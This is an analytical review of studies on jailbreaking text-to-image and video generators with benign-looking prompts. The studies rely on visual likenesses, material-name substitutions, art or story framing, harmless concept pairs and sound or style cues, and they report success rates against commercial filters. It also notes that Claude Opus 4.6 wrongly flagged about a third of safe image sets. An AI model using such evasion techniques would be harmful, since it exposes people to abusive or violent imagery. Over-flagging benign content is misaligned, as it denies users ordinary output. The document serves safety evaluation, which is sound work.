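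At least three raters considered the prompt safe in only 789 of 1,520 submissions. The raters judged about 470 submissions, or 31 percent, to have a safe prompt and an unsafe picture, which is the combination the competition was looking for. The 31 percent is not an estimate of how often safe prompts produce unsafe pictures, because participants submitted only pictures they had picked out as harmful. They tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted about 1,240 of them.

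Quaye and colleagues also calculated a normalised form of PMI between the words in the submitted prompts and the kinds of harm. "Ketchup", "red" and "wine" were associated with violence, which visual similarity to blood explains. "Beach", "ocean" and the names of several digital artists were associated with nudity. An ocean doesn't look like a naked body, which suggests a learned association, although participants looking for nudity may have set many of their scenes at the beach. Every prompt in this calculation had already led to a picture that somebody considered harmful, so the figures show which kind of harm a word is associated with, not whether the word makes harm more likely. A single participant had also supplied 37 percent of the submissions, and the team analysed only a random sample of that participant's prompts.

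### Language models as prompt writers

In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used four language models to expand the competition's set of prompts. They chose 1,000 prompts, 250 for each of four kinds of harm, and the models rewrote them using seven strategies, producing 27,650 new prompts. DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion then each generated one image per new prompt, more than 138,000 in all.

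The list of strategies is more useful here than the competition's because it separates tricks from ordinary language. The team describes visual similarity and coded language as mostly adversarial. The other five can occur in normal use: vagueness, negation, double meanings, and mentions of places or of demographic groups. Vague prompts come closest to exploiting learned associations. For "Friday prayers", one model drew only Muslims, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays. With negation, the prompt names the unwanted thing to exclude it, so a keyword filter could match the word, but the model draws the thing anyway.

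NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged 31 percent of the pictures from the new prompts and 41 percent of those from the original prompts. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter flagged 36 and 15 percent, and Q16, which detects inappropriate content more generally, flagged 12 and 18 percent. The team calls the two sets comparable on average. However, participants had already selected the original pictures as harmful, while the new ones were single draws, so the comparison puts the new prompts at a disadvantage.

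NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged 36 percent of the pictures from the sexual prompts, but also 31 percent of those from prompts about bias or hate and 26 percent of those from violent prompts. Either these models add nudity to pictures of almost anything, which would be association on a large scale, or the detector raises many false alarms. People would have to check the pictures to find out which.

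Prompts from real users raise similar problems. Schramowski collected 4,703 prompts written for Stable Diffusion. A text classifier rated only 1.5 percent of them as toxic, but 39 percent of the resulting pictures counted as inappropriate. Frequent words had no apparent correlation with inappropriate pictures, which fits the idea that several weak cues add up. But the prompts came from a gallery search for pictures that matched 26 phrases describing harmful content, so the rate was bound to be high. A prompt rated as non-toxic may also be an open request for such content, because a toxicity classifier mainly looks for abusive language and can miss a polite request for a nude.

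*ART* (2024) presents a system that automatically searches for safe prompts that produce unsafe images. Its team collected 8,183 prompts from the same gallery, each of which passed three text detectors but had a picture that failed at least one of three image detectors. They trained a language model and a vision-language model on these examples, then used the two together to generate new prompts. Between 56 and 63 percent of the new prompts succeeded against Stable Diffusion without added safeguards, depending on which of three versions was tested. Ordinary photo captions succeeded 6 percent of the time on the oldest version.

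The comparison with captions shows that the choice of prompt matters, but the test for success was lenient. A prompt succeeded if it passed four text detectors and any of six image detectors flagged any of its five pictures, so each prompt had 30 chances to produce a flagged image. In the violence category on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 78 percent of the safe prompts succeeded, although the most sensitive detector flagged only 34 percent of the individual pictures.

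The team also checked whether some of the links that *ART* used were already in its training prompts. One of ART's prompts used ketchup in place of blood, as did five of the 8,183 training prompts. Another used the name Eve and produced an image of a naked woman. Eve occurs in 11 of the training prompts, in ten of them together with Adam. So a language model can pick up such a link from a handful of examples. But ART learned only how to write prompts from this data, and explaining why Stable Diffusion drew what it did would require examining the image model's own training data. Ketchup works because it looks like blood, while Eve is presumably an association, since painters have usually shown her naked. A third prompt asked for a fight between two celebrities whose names never occur together in the training prompts. The team takes this as a sign of creativity, but the prompt asks for the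 fight directly.

These experiments give no support to the conjecture that guidance exaggerates associations. The team varied the guidance scale on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2.5 to 12.5 and found no clear connection with the success rate. This is a weak test, because each setting had its own set of 51 prompts and the success rate combined all three routes.

### Newer models

Prompts found on older models still work on at least one newer model. The ART team tried 255 of the competition's prompts on FLUX.1-dev, which the participants had never used. Of these, 197 passed the text detectors, and 61 percent of those gave at least one flagged picture in five. This is expected if models trained on similar data learn similar associations, but prompts that rely on likeness or paraphrase should carry over just as well.

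In April 2026, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, tested rewordings that need no technical skill. They tried five kinds on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, with 150 attempts each, and judged the results with existing safety checkers and by inspection. Success rates ranged from 49 to 74 percent. The most successful kind replaced sensitive terms with the names of materials and worked in 69 to 74 percent of attempts. The others presented the request as art, education, lifestyle photography or part of a harmless story. (Four of the twenty rates, 63.00 percent among them, can't result from 150 attempts, so the figures are best read as approximate.)

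The success rate also depends on the number of pictures per prompt. On an older version of Stable Diffusion, the material strategy succeeded 52 percent of the time with one picture and 72 percent with four, averaged over three automatic checkers.

These are high rates for systems with several layers of protection, but they mostly measure paraphrase and likeness. The prompt writer wants the forbidden content and disguises the request. Learned associations may still contribute to these rates. A prompt that refers to classical sculpture doesn't have to mention nudity, because so many classical sculptures are nude. Mustafa and colleagues didn't compare matched prompts with and without such references, so their results can't show how much association contributes.

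Perception-guided jailbreak, an earlier method, automatically replaces a restricted word with a phrase for something that looks similar, so the image keeps its intended meaning. Removing pictures of blood from the training data would not stop this method as long as the model can still draw red sauce, which looks like blood.

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, September 2026) is the most recent automated search. It started from 30 safe prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, and a multimodal language model revised them over 20 rounds, with three pictures per round. On the open models, an attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation tool passed the prompt and a judge found at least one of the pictures harmful. On a commercial service, the prompt had to pass the service's own moderation instead. The study used three automatic judges.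 Three people also assessed a sample of 220 pairs for each open model, counting a success when the prompt looked benign and the picture was harmful.

| Target model | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | Google SafeSearch | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% | 12.0% |
| Safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.5% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
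| Safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Stable Diffusion's commercial service | 50.5% | 38.0% | 1.2% | not tested |

For FLUX, the success rate is 59 percent or 1 percent depending on the judge. Gemma 3's figures are probably too high, because it also supplied the feedback during the search, which pushed the search towards whatever it flags. SafeSearch covers mainly adult and violent content, and is conservative even about those. The human figures are the most informative, and they are far below those of the two language-model judges. The three human judges also disagreed a great deal. On FLUX, all three saw a success in only 2 percent of cases, while at least one did in 37 percent.

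In Gemma 3's ratings, the rates for the two safety-trained models were roughly half those for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but human raters found no such difference. Neither result measures the effect of safety training, because the study didn't include the two older models without it. The human raters' rates also have a margin of error of about 4 points, with 220 pairs per model.

Some of Ma and colleagues' example prompts openly describe gore or terror. They got past a moderation tool, but they are not harmless, and the model drew what they described. This may explain part of the gap between the automatic judges and the human judges, who also had to find the prompt benign. A few other examples contain no hint of harm, and learned association seems a more likely explanation for the images they produced.

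Direct requests work better where there is no filter. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a human evaluation of 1,500 images that five open models generated from plainly unsafe prompts. Evaluators found harmful content in 89 percent of the images from gory prompts, 48 percent from sexual prompts and 35 percent from prompts about self-harm. Although the two studies used different models and criteria, these rates are far higher than the 11 or 15 percent in the other study. Harmless words are useful against a filtered service, but an attacker with an open model has little reason to use them. Learned associations also expose people to harmful content they never wanted.

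### Ordinary descriptions of people

Studies of bias provide the clearest evidence for association because they compare prompts that differ in a single word. Schramowski combined the names of 50 nationalities with an ambiguous word for the human figure, which could equally have produced a medical chart. Stable Diffusion generated 100 images for each nationality, and a classifier checked them for exposed genitalia. It flagged an average of 35 percent of images across countries, but over 75 percent for Japan, more than double the average.

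This study also examined the training data. Among the 100 pictures that best matched the Japanese version of the prompt, 90 percent showed explicit nudity, against an average of 22 percent for the 50 countries. Japan therefore stands out in both the data and the output, as association predicts. Its rate is about four times the average in the data and about twice the average in the output, where the average is higher.

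CLIP selected the 100 pictures, so the 90 percent is not the share of nudity among all pictures with those words in the caption. CLIP has learned its own associations, and if it links a nationality with nudity, it will rank nude pictures higher. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses CLIP's text encoder, so the experiment can't show how much the generator learned from its captioned pictures and how much came from the encoder.

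The word for the human figure may itself invite nudity, but a later study left it out of its prompts. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) describes pictures that Stable Diffusion generated of women from different countries. An image classifier gave the pictures for "woman" an average score of 0.26 for "sexy", on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt specified that the woman was from Colombia, Venezuela or Peru, the averages were between 0.6 and 0.8. The true values are probably higher, because Stable Diffusion's filter withheld 17 of the 150 pictures for these three countries as too explicit. American and European women mostly appeared in headshots. A country's name doesn't look like a sexualised body and isn't a euphemism for one, so neither likeness nor paraphrase can explain the higher scores.

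Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, looked for the same bias in CLIP itself. They collected ordinary, non-sexualised photographs of women and men in business, medicine and science. For each photograph $x$, let $s(x)$ be its average similarity to sexual descriptions minus its average similarity to descriptions of the profession. The effect size is

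$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } s(x) \text{ for women} - \text{mean of } s(x) \text{ for men}}{\text{standard deviation of } s(x) \text{ for all}}$$

A positive value means that CLIP places the women closer to the sexual descriptions than it places the men. The effect was statistically significant in eight of nine CLIP models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. It reached 1.20, and 0.80 counts as large. Each field had only 20 photographs per gender, so other differences between the photographs may have affected the result.

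The bias also appeared in generated pictures. Wolfe and colleagues gave two image generators that rely on CLIP, including Stable Diffusion, neutral prompts that stated only a young person's age and gender. A classifier flagged the pictures of girls as sexualised far more often than those of boys, for which the rate never exceeded 9 percent. The prompts were otherwise the same, so the difference comes from the gender word. A keyword filter can't block such an ordinary word, and the user may be a parent who wants a picture for a birthday card.

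All of these comparisons used models from 2022 or earlier. The nationality prompts have since become a standard benchmark. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) still uses them to test a safeguard and describes them as "linguistically benign" but reliable in producing nudity. The 2026 tests on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen used disguised requests, so they don't show how often these systems still sexualise an ordinary description of a woman.

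## Safe concepts whose combination is harmful

A picture can break the operator's rules even when no single object in it is forbidden. A syringe is fine in a leaflet about vaccination, and white powder is fine in a picture of somebody baking, but a syringe next to a small heap of white powder suggests drug use. An attacker who wants that picture can ask for both objects by name, and neither name belongs on a blocklist.

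In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out that work on safer image models had focused on single risky concepts and neglected harmful combinations of safe ones. Zhang and colleagues have since built a benchmark for these combinations, which they named TwoHamsters because hamsters are solitary animals and two forced to live together will fight to the death.

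### A formal definition

Let $F(x)$ be true if the content $x$ complies with some safety policy. Two concepts $v_1$ and $v_2$ form a harmful combination if

$$F(v_1) \wedge F(v_2) \wedge \neg F(v_1 \oplus v_2)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and $v_1 \oplus v_2$ is a picture in which the two concepts appear together and interact. For example, a syringe and a powder are each safe on their own, but a picture of them together is harmful.

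The definition extends to any number of concepts, as long as every smaller group of them is safe. Without that condition, a harmful pair plus a lamp would count as a harmful trio. Zhang and colleagues give examples with three and four everyday concepts, but they measured only pairs.

The policy $F$ has to evaluate the whole picture, and the same two objects can appear in very different pictures. Many injectable medicines come as a white powder that a nurse dissolves before use, so blocklisting "syringe" and "powder" as a pair would block illustrations for a nursing textbook. Which combinations are acceptable also changes over time and between cultures. Zhang and colleagues note that a new meme can make a harmless combination offensive.

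### How the benchmark was built

The team asked language models to propose pairs that would violate the safety policies of commercial image services. The models answered in the roles of people from different regions, cultures and beliefs, because a combination that offends one group may mean nothing to another. A committee of experts then selected 51 pairs that met the definition: 14 involve hate and discrimination, 12 violence and physical harm, 9 regulated goods and activities, 8 disasters and other public crises, 5 sexual content and 3 harassment. Many of the pairs in the hate category put members of an ethnic or religious group next to an ordinary object that appears in a racist caricature or is offensive to their religion.

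The team then assembled about 20,000 prompts, some from existing material and some from language models. A blocklist removed every prompt with explicit wording, so a keyword filter of the same kind can't catch anything in TwoHamsters. This is a condition of the test, not a finding. Further steps removed prompts too similar to others and prompts whose pictures didn't show the intended concepts. Each remaining example has a written explanation of the harm, which reviewers compared with the picture. The researchers did all of this manual work themselves, so the labels reflect the judgement of a small group.

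An automatic judge rates the pictures. It consists of CLIP's unchanged image encoder and three small classifiers. Two of them each check for one of the concepts, and the third decides whether the picture is unsafe. An attack counts as successful only if both concepts are present and the picture is rated unsafe. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings on 500 pictures from TwoHamsters, but only 0.49 on 500 pictures from Nie and colleagues' collection, which contains combinations that were new to the judge. The judge is a reasonable substitute for human raters on these 51 pairs, but much less so on others.

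### Why weak models look safer than they are

The simplest measure of safety is the share of pictures that don't succeed as attacks. Let $B$ mean that a picture shows both concepts and $U$ that it is unsafe. The defence rate is then

$$D = 1 - P(B \wedge U)$$

This rewards a model for failing to draw both concepts, so Zhang and colleagues also report a conditional defence rate, which counts only pictures that show both:

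$$D_B = 1 - P(U \mid B)$$

Since $P(B \wedge U) = P(B)\,P(U \mid B)$, $D$ and $D_B$ are related by $D = 1 - P(B)(1 - D_B)$. This relation gives an estimate of how often each model drew both concepts.

| Model | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate | Implied share of pictures with both concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 58.5% | 14.7% | about 49% |
| FLUX.1 | 1.57% | 0.93% | about 99% |

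The older model is 57 points safer than FLUX.1 by the simple measure but only 14 points safer by the conditional measure, because most of its apparent safety comes from failing to draw what the user asked for. An attacker who makes four independent attempts would still get at least one harmful picture 88 percent of the time.

The remaining 14 points may not reflect a safeguard either, because an old model can draw both objects but put them in opposite corners, or draw them too badly for anyone to think of drugs.

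The same pattern appears among newer models. In an earlier version of the audit, from April 2026, Janus-Pro had a defence rate of 19.0 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for FLUX.1, though Janus-Pro is more recent. It also drew single concepts on request less reliably, succeeding 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent for FLUX.1. Zhang and colleagues call this an "Instruction-Safety" dilemma, in which a model that follows instructions better also produces harmful combinations more reliably.

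However, FLUX.1's result partly reflects how the prompts were chosen. The team screened them using FLUX.1's own pictures, which favours prompts that this model can draw. The judge could also lower the conditional rates. It was trained on pictures of the same 51 pairs. If few of those pictures showed a pair in a harmless setting, the judge may have learned that the two objects together are always unsafe, and would then count the nurse's medicine as drug use.

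The conditional rate also has a drawback for commercial services, because it excludes refused requests as well as pictures that fail to show both concepts. It describes only what happens once a service has drawn both concepts, so users may see that outcome far less often than the rate suggests.

### Combining pictures instead of words

Many current systems also accept pictures as input. A user can upload a picture of each concept and ask the system to merge them (fusion), or upload one picture and ask for the other concept to be added (editing). Zhang and colleagues tested both, and tried each editing task in both directions. The conditional defence rates were:

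| System | Text prompt | Fusion | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-2 | 4.2% | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 7.5% | 24.7% | 29.9% |
| Step1x | 5.2% | no result | 28.4% |

The systems did better with uploaded pictures, but at least 70 percent of the pictures with both concepts were still harmful. It isn't clear why the rates improved. A system may recognise a risky combination more easily when one of the parts is supplied as a picture. It may also combine uploaded pictures less smoothly, so that the two objects seem unrelated.

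For *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned them into text prompts, edits, fusions and series of edits, keeping the intended result the same so the methods could be compared. GPT-5 produced harmful output more often from fusion (34.8 percent of cases) than from text (26.4 percent). For Gemini 2.5 the rates were nearly equal, at 43.5 percent from fusion and 44.0 percent from text.

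These rates include refusals and failed drawings, so they aren't directly comparable with those from TwoHamsters. The harm also differs. Lee and colleagues built every description around an element that violates policy by itself, then divided the request so that each input seemed safe. The finished picture can therefore contain something forbidden, which an output check could find. In TwoHamsters, every object in the finished picture is acceptable by itself.

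Weak models look safe in this test as well. Three open models that can merge pictures produced harmful output in only 26 to 29 percent of fusions, less than either commercial system, but in 43 to 60 percent of cases from text. Refusals explain little of the low rate for fusions. Lee and colleagues rated a refusal 0, a harmless output 1 and a harmful one 2 or 3. The three models averaged between 1.43 and 1.46 for fusion, so none of them can have refused more than about 11 percent of the requests. Most of the time, their output didn't show the intended harm.

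### A harmless picture with harmless writing in it

A harmful combination can also pair a picture with text inside it. A "drinking water" label is harmless, and so is a picture of a canister of cleaning fluid, but putting that label on the canister could get someone poisoned. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) named this attack after pragmatics, the study of how meaning depends on context.

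The researchers had GPT-4 write prompts that each described a scene and the words on a sign. They discarded prompts in which either part was unsafe alone and kept the strongest tenth of the rest. The resulting 1,400 prompts cover hate speech (500), physical harm (400), fraud (300) and pornography (200). Nine models generated images from the prompts, and GPT-4o judged the images. The table shows the attack success rates and how well each model renders text, measured as the share of text that a character-recognition program could match at least in part.

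| Model | Writing matched in part | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 3.3% | 7.4% |
| DALL·E 2 | 4.9% | 25.1% |
| GlyphControl | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 16.4% | 38.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 18.5% | 44.4% |
| Proteus | 31.4% | 62.9% |
| DeepFloyd | 37.0% | 59.1% |
| OpenDalle | 48.4% | 69.1% |
| DALL·E 3 | 50.4% | 68.2% |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion that steers away from inappropriate content, has by far the lowest success rate, but Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to its illegible writing. DALL·E 3 was among the worst, although it had more safeguards than the open models. Its figure covers only the 76.9 percent of pictures that passed OpenAI's filters, so about 52 percent of all requests led to a harmful picture.

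The ranking is more reliable than the individual rates. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on only 74 percent of 482 pictures, and it wrongly flagged 24 percent of the safe ones. If it wrongly flagged safe pictures equally often for every model, even a perfectly safe model would score about 24 percent. Safe Latent Diffusion scored 7.4 percent, so the rate of false flags must differ from model to model.

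Liu and colleagues also tested the blocklists of two commercial services, Midjourney and Leonardo.AI. They mixed the 1,400 unsafe prompts with 5,600 safe variants, so a filter that let everything through would be right 80 percent of the time. The blocklists did slightly worse, at 79.1 to 79.8 percent depending on the category, because they blocked more safe prompts than unsafe ones.

Newer models can write whole paragraphs, which allows a more direct attack. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) got seven models to put text that is harmful in itself, such as a fraudulent notice, into ordinary-looking scenes, with an average success rate of 66 percent.

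### Links in the model and links in the viewer's mind

When Copilot Designer responded to the prompt "car accident" with an image of a sexualised woman, it added something the user had not requested, because the model itself linked the two. A model that draws a syringe and white powder on request adds nothing, and the viewer infers drug use from the combination. That inference is hardly a learned association in the sense of the earlier sections.

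If syringes and white powder never appeared together in a model's training pictures, the model would have no reason to add powder to a picture of a syringe. But if it followed instructions well, it would still draw both for a user who asked for both, and people would still see a drug scene. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own attack would likewise work even if no training example combined picture and writing in an unsafe way. They do think such examples contribute to the problem, and they found them in 1.6 percent of a sample of 1,000 captioned pictures from LAION-400M.

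For the same reason, one remedy Zhang and colleagues proposed in April would not be enough. They suggested training models so that $P(A \mid B) \approx P(A)$, which brings the PMI between $A$ and $B$ to about zero. This would help when a model adds $A$ to pictures of $B$ unasked, but not when a prompt names both.

#### Does the model represent the harm at all?

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that models recognise these combinations as harmful. They plotted CLIP's vectors for pictures of the pairs and found them near or between the vectors for the two safe parts, with no separate unsafe region. The pictures were also more similar to text that named the parts than to text that named the harm. They also examined attention maps in FLUX.1, which show which areas of a picture are most strongly connected with a given word. The words for the objects matched the right areas, but words for the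 harm did not match the two objects together.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has gaps. The plot squeezes vectors with hundreds of numbers into two dimensions and can lose a boundary in the process. The comparison with text is also easy to pass for a model that does know the link: any picture of a syringe and powder should match "a syringe and white powder" better than "drug abuse". A better test would ask whether the two objects together bring a picture closer to the harm than their separate effects would predict. Let $s(x,h)$ be CLIP's score for a picture $x$ and a text $h$ that names the harm. With pictures of both objects ($x_{12}$), of each one alone ($x_1$, $x_2$) and of neither ($x_0$), the extra effect of the combination is

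$$\Delta = s(x_{12},h) - s(x_1,h) - s(x_2,h) + s(x_0,h)$$

An ideally trained CLIP's score is PMI plus a constant, and the constant cancels in $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is zero, the two objects contribute separately to the score. If it is positive, CLIP has learned something about the pair from its training captions.

The result would probably differ between pairs. Some captions on photographs of drug use mention drugs, so CLIP may well have learned to associate a syringe and powder with drug use, but racist caricatures seldom have captions that call them racist. A generator that has learned the drug link could also strengthen the suggestion of drug use. If the prompt mentions only the two objects, the generator has to choose the setting, and a dirty bathroom suggests drug use much more strongly than a pharmacy does. The same picture can therefore depend on both a link the model has learned and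 one the viewer makes, and the success rates for TwoHamsters don't separate the two.

The benchmark's own judge also shows that CLIP's vectors contain more information than the plot suggests. Its small classifiers use only these vectors and recognise the individual concepts with more than 98 percent accuracy, so the vectors are enough to detect that both parts are present. The judge learned from human labels that the combination is harmful, and other detectors trained in a similar way missed more cases on new pairs.

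#### Models that do recognise the link

A model can also learn an association that people make, though not necessarily the model that generates the picture. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected sets of pictures that are harmless individually but form a harmful story together, and mixed them with an equal number of safe sets.

| Model or service | Harmful sets recognised | Safe sets wrongly flagged |
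|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.7% |

The three large multimodal language models evidently detect many of the links that a human viewer would make. They may do worse on other material, because Lv and colleagues used the same three models to help label the collection. When all three gave the same answer, it became the label, and people decided the remaining cases. Claude Opus 4.6 also flagged almost a third of the safe sets as harmful, so part of its high score comes from flagging too many sets.

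Captions of ordinary photographs mostly don't express such hostile links, but co-occurrence statistics can also reveal them when taken from texts that do. Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *TIDIER*, built a safeguard around a database of harmful relations between groups of people and ordinary objects or actions. They wrote seven of its patterns by hand from the research literature on hate speech. They extracted another 24 from collections of hateful text by counting which actions and objects often occur with a particular group.

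Searching a generator's training captions for dangerous associations may therefore reveal the sexualised women in accident scenes. But the group and the object in a racist caricature could have a PMI of zero, or a negative one if they rarely appear in the same caption, and the model would still draw the picture. Finding that danger requires evidence of how people interpret the combination. Even a count of hateful texts would miss a new insult until enough people had used it.

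## Sound, style and sequence as cues in video generation

Video prompts leave much more unspecified than image prompts. A prompt for a picture of a syringe and white powder names everything the viewer needs to see, but a five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, and the model has to fill in what moves, what happens and in what order. A harmless description of a sound can influence what the model fills in, because most sounds have a typical cause. A description of how a scene begins and ends can do the same, because something must have happened in between.

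### SPARK

*SPARK* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, November 2025, revised March 2026) presents an attack on video generators that uses descriptions of sounds. Each prompt combines a neutral scene, a sound that has a usual cause, and a style that sets a mood. The prompt is meant to avoid naming the forbidden event. According to the team, the model has learned what normally causes the sound and shows that cause in the video, while the style makes a disturbing version of the scene more likely. They point out that a scream is a consequence of violence, not another word for it, which distinguishes the attack from visual synonyms such as "red liquid" for blood.

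The team also gives a formula. Let $h$ be the harmful event, $n$ the scene, $a$ the sound and $s$ the style. Then, they suggest,

$$p(h \mid n,a,s) \propto p(h \mid a)\,p(h \mid s)\,p(h \mid n)$$

This needs a correction. Each factor on the right already includes $p(h)$, the overall frequency of the event, so the product counts it three times. By Bayes' rule, $p(a \mid h) = p(h \mid a)\,p(a)/p(h)$, and the same goes for $s$ and $n$. If the three parts are independent of each other given any possible event, then

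$$p(h \mid n,a,s) \propto p(h)\,p(a \mid h)\,p(s \mid h)\,p(n \mid h) \propto \frac{p(h \mid a)\,p(h \mid s)\,p(h \mid n)}{p(h)^2}$$

The difference is large for rare events. If 0.1 percent of clips show the event and none of the three parts is related to it, the answer should still be 0.1 percent, but the original formula gives one in a billion. If each part alone raises the probability to 1 percent, the corrected formula gives about 50 percent, in line with the earlier odds calculation, while the original gives one in a million.

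The mistake doesn't affect the attack, because SPARK finds its prompts by trial and never calculates the formula. A more serious problem is that even the corrected formula treats each part separately, although the team's main claim is that the harm emerges from the combination. A scream suggests different events on a roller coaster and in an empty house, even if neither place has much to do with violence, and a product of separate factors can't represent that difference. The parts also overlap. Films with a menacing style contain more screams than most, so the formula counts some evidence twice.

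### Results on seven models

The test used 700 unsafe requests from T2VSafetyBench, an existing collection for video generators, with 50 requests in each of 14 categories. Ying and colleagues compared SPARK with the plain requests and with two attacks that other researchers had developed for image generators, Ring-A-Bell and DACA. GPT-4 judged one frame per second of each clip. These are the average success rates:

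| Model | Plain request | Ring-A-Bell | DACA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse V5 (commercial) | 28% | 15% | 29% | 52% |
| Hailuo 02 (commercial) | 33% | 28% | 31% | 60% |
| Kling 2.1 (commercial) | 35% | 24% | 33% | 58% |
| Seedance 1.0 (commercial) | 34% | 15% | 27% | 52% |
| Wan 2.1 (open) | 42% | 8% | 30% | 45% |
| CogVideoX (open) | 47% | 27% | 35% | 50% |
| HunyuanVideo (open) | 49% | 24% | 36% | 55% |

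SPARK beat plain requests by 23 percentage points on average on the commercial models, but by only 3 to 6 points on the open ones, which have no built-in filters. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from getting past safeguards. The cues hardly make harmful content more likely than a plain request does. Still, a prompt that doesn't name the event does about as well as one that does, as the theory predicts.

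The comparison favours SPARK in one respect, because its search generated about six clips per request, while a plain request got a single attempt. Plain requests succeeded 32.5 percent of the time on average on the commercial models. At that rate, six independent attempts would succeed at least once 91 percent of the time. The true figure for six plain attempts must be lower, because a filter that rejects a prompt once will usually reject it again, so real attempts aren't independent.

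GPT-4's verdicts are also less certain than their reported correlation of 0.986 with human judgements suggests. That figure compares average rates for whole categories, and errors on individual clips mostly cancel out in such averages. GPT-4 also saw the original prompt, which may have made it more likely to judge a clip harmful, although it was instructed to judge only the frames.

Success rates on the commercial models were 82 to 94 percent for pornography, but only 20 to 28 percent for public figures and 16 to 28 percent for copyright. Generic cues can't specify an identity. A scream makes violence more likely, but a sound that anyone might make has a PMI of about zero with any particular person, so it doesn't distinguish one politician from another.

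The low rates only weakly support this explanation, however, because plain requests did even worse in these two categories. On the open models, where no filter intervened, plain requests succeeded 4 to 8 percent of the time for public figures and 2 to 4 percent for copyright. Perhaps these models can't draw many recognisable people and characters, or GPT-4 didn't recognise them.

### Removing one part at a time

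Ying and colleagues tested what each part contributes by running the attack without it, using 15 requests per category. On Hailuo, removing the scene cut the success rate to zero in nine of the 14 categories. Removing the sound reduced it from 53 to 20 percent for both pornography and violence. Removing the style reduced it from 80 to 40 percent for gore and from 53 to 27 percent for discrimination.

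The team says the scene matters because safeguards flag the rest of the prompt when it has no innocent context. But when they probed Hailuo, they found a filter on its output and none on its prompts. A simpler explanation is that a prompt with no scene doesn't specify who or what the clip should show, so the model has little to build a harmful event from.

These figures also don't match the main results. In the smaller experiments, the complete attack succeeded 38 percent of the time on Pixverse (52 percent in the main table), 48 percent on Hailuo (60), 34 percent on Kling (58) and 34 percent on Seedance (52). The 24-point gap on Kling, across 210 requests, is far too large to be chance. The pornography figures for Hailuo are the hardest to reconcile. In the main test 47 of 50 requests succeeded, so any 15 of them would include at least 12 successes, or 80 percent. In the experiment that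 removed parts of the attack, the complete version succeeded 53 percent of the time. Something other than the choice of requests must have differed, and the paper doesn't explain what.

Comparing complete and incomplete prompts may still be fair if all ran under the same conditions. The drops are large enough to suggest that both sound and style matter on Hailuo, but a single request shifts a category's result by 6.7 points.

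### A strict blocklist and a reader of prompts

In another test on Hailuo, the team added blocklists for pornography, violence and illegal activities, and tried 15 requests in each category. SPARK's average success rate fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent, while the rate for plain requests fell from 48.9 to 6.7 percent. Ring-A-Bell and DACA both ended up at about 15.5 percent.

This test measures how often each attack uses listed words. SPARK's successes fell from 39 to 36, with one lost in each category, so even its prompts sometimes contained explicit vocabulary. Its 80 percent success rate comes from only 45 requests, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 66 to 89 percent. The three categories are also among those where SPARK does best. *SafeCA* (2026) tested keyword detection as the only defence against a different collection of attacks and measured an attack success rate of 19.33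 percent, so blocklists evidently work better against some attacks than others. The filter hardly affected harmless videos.

A second defence had GPT-4 read each prompt and filter out those with harmful intent. SPARK still succeeded 14 percent of the time on Pixverse, 27 percent on Hailuo and 20 percent on Kling, while plain requests succeeded no more than 3 percent of the time on any model. Ying and colleagues report 30 percent for Seedance and present this as a sign of SPARK's resilience, but their figures for the 14 categories average 24 percent. How much the filter helped on Seedance also depends on whether SPARK's normal success rate there is 34 or 52 percent.

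The team's results don't fully support its claim that a reader of prompts can't detect the attack because the harmful meaning arises only inside the video model. GPT-4 stopped well over half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Pixverse, so the wording must often have given them away. In a further experiment, success dropped sharply when the team allowed only prompts that a language model rated as almost entirely harmless. The best setting permitted "semantically suggestive language". Some of SPARK's success therefore comes from hints that an attentive reader would understand, which is closer to paraphrase than to association. But an operator couldn't simply adopt GPT-4 as a filter, because the test didn't measure how many ordinary prompts for horror films it would also have blocked.

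### A sound, or the word for a sound?

SPARK's central claim is that video models have learned a link from sounds to visible events, but none of its experiments isolates such a link. The attack describes the sound in words, and GPT-4 judged silent frames, so the results would have been the same for models that had never processed a soundtrack. A text encoder could have learned the association from text alone, because "scream" often occurs near words for violence. The video model could also have learned that clips captioned with the word "screaming" tend to look violent.

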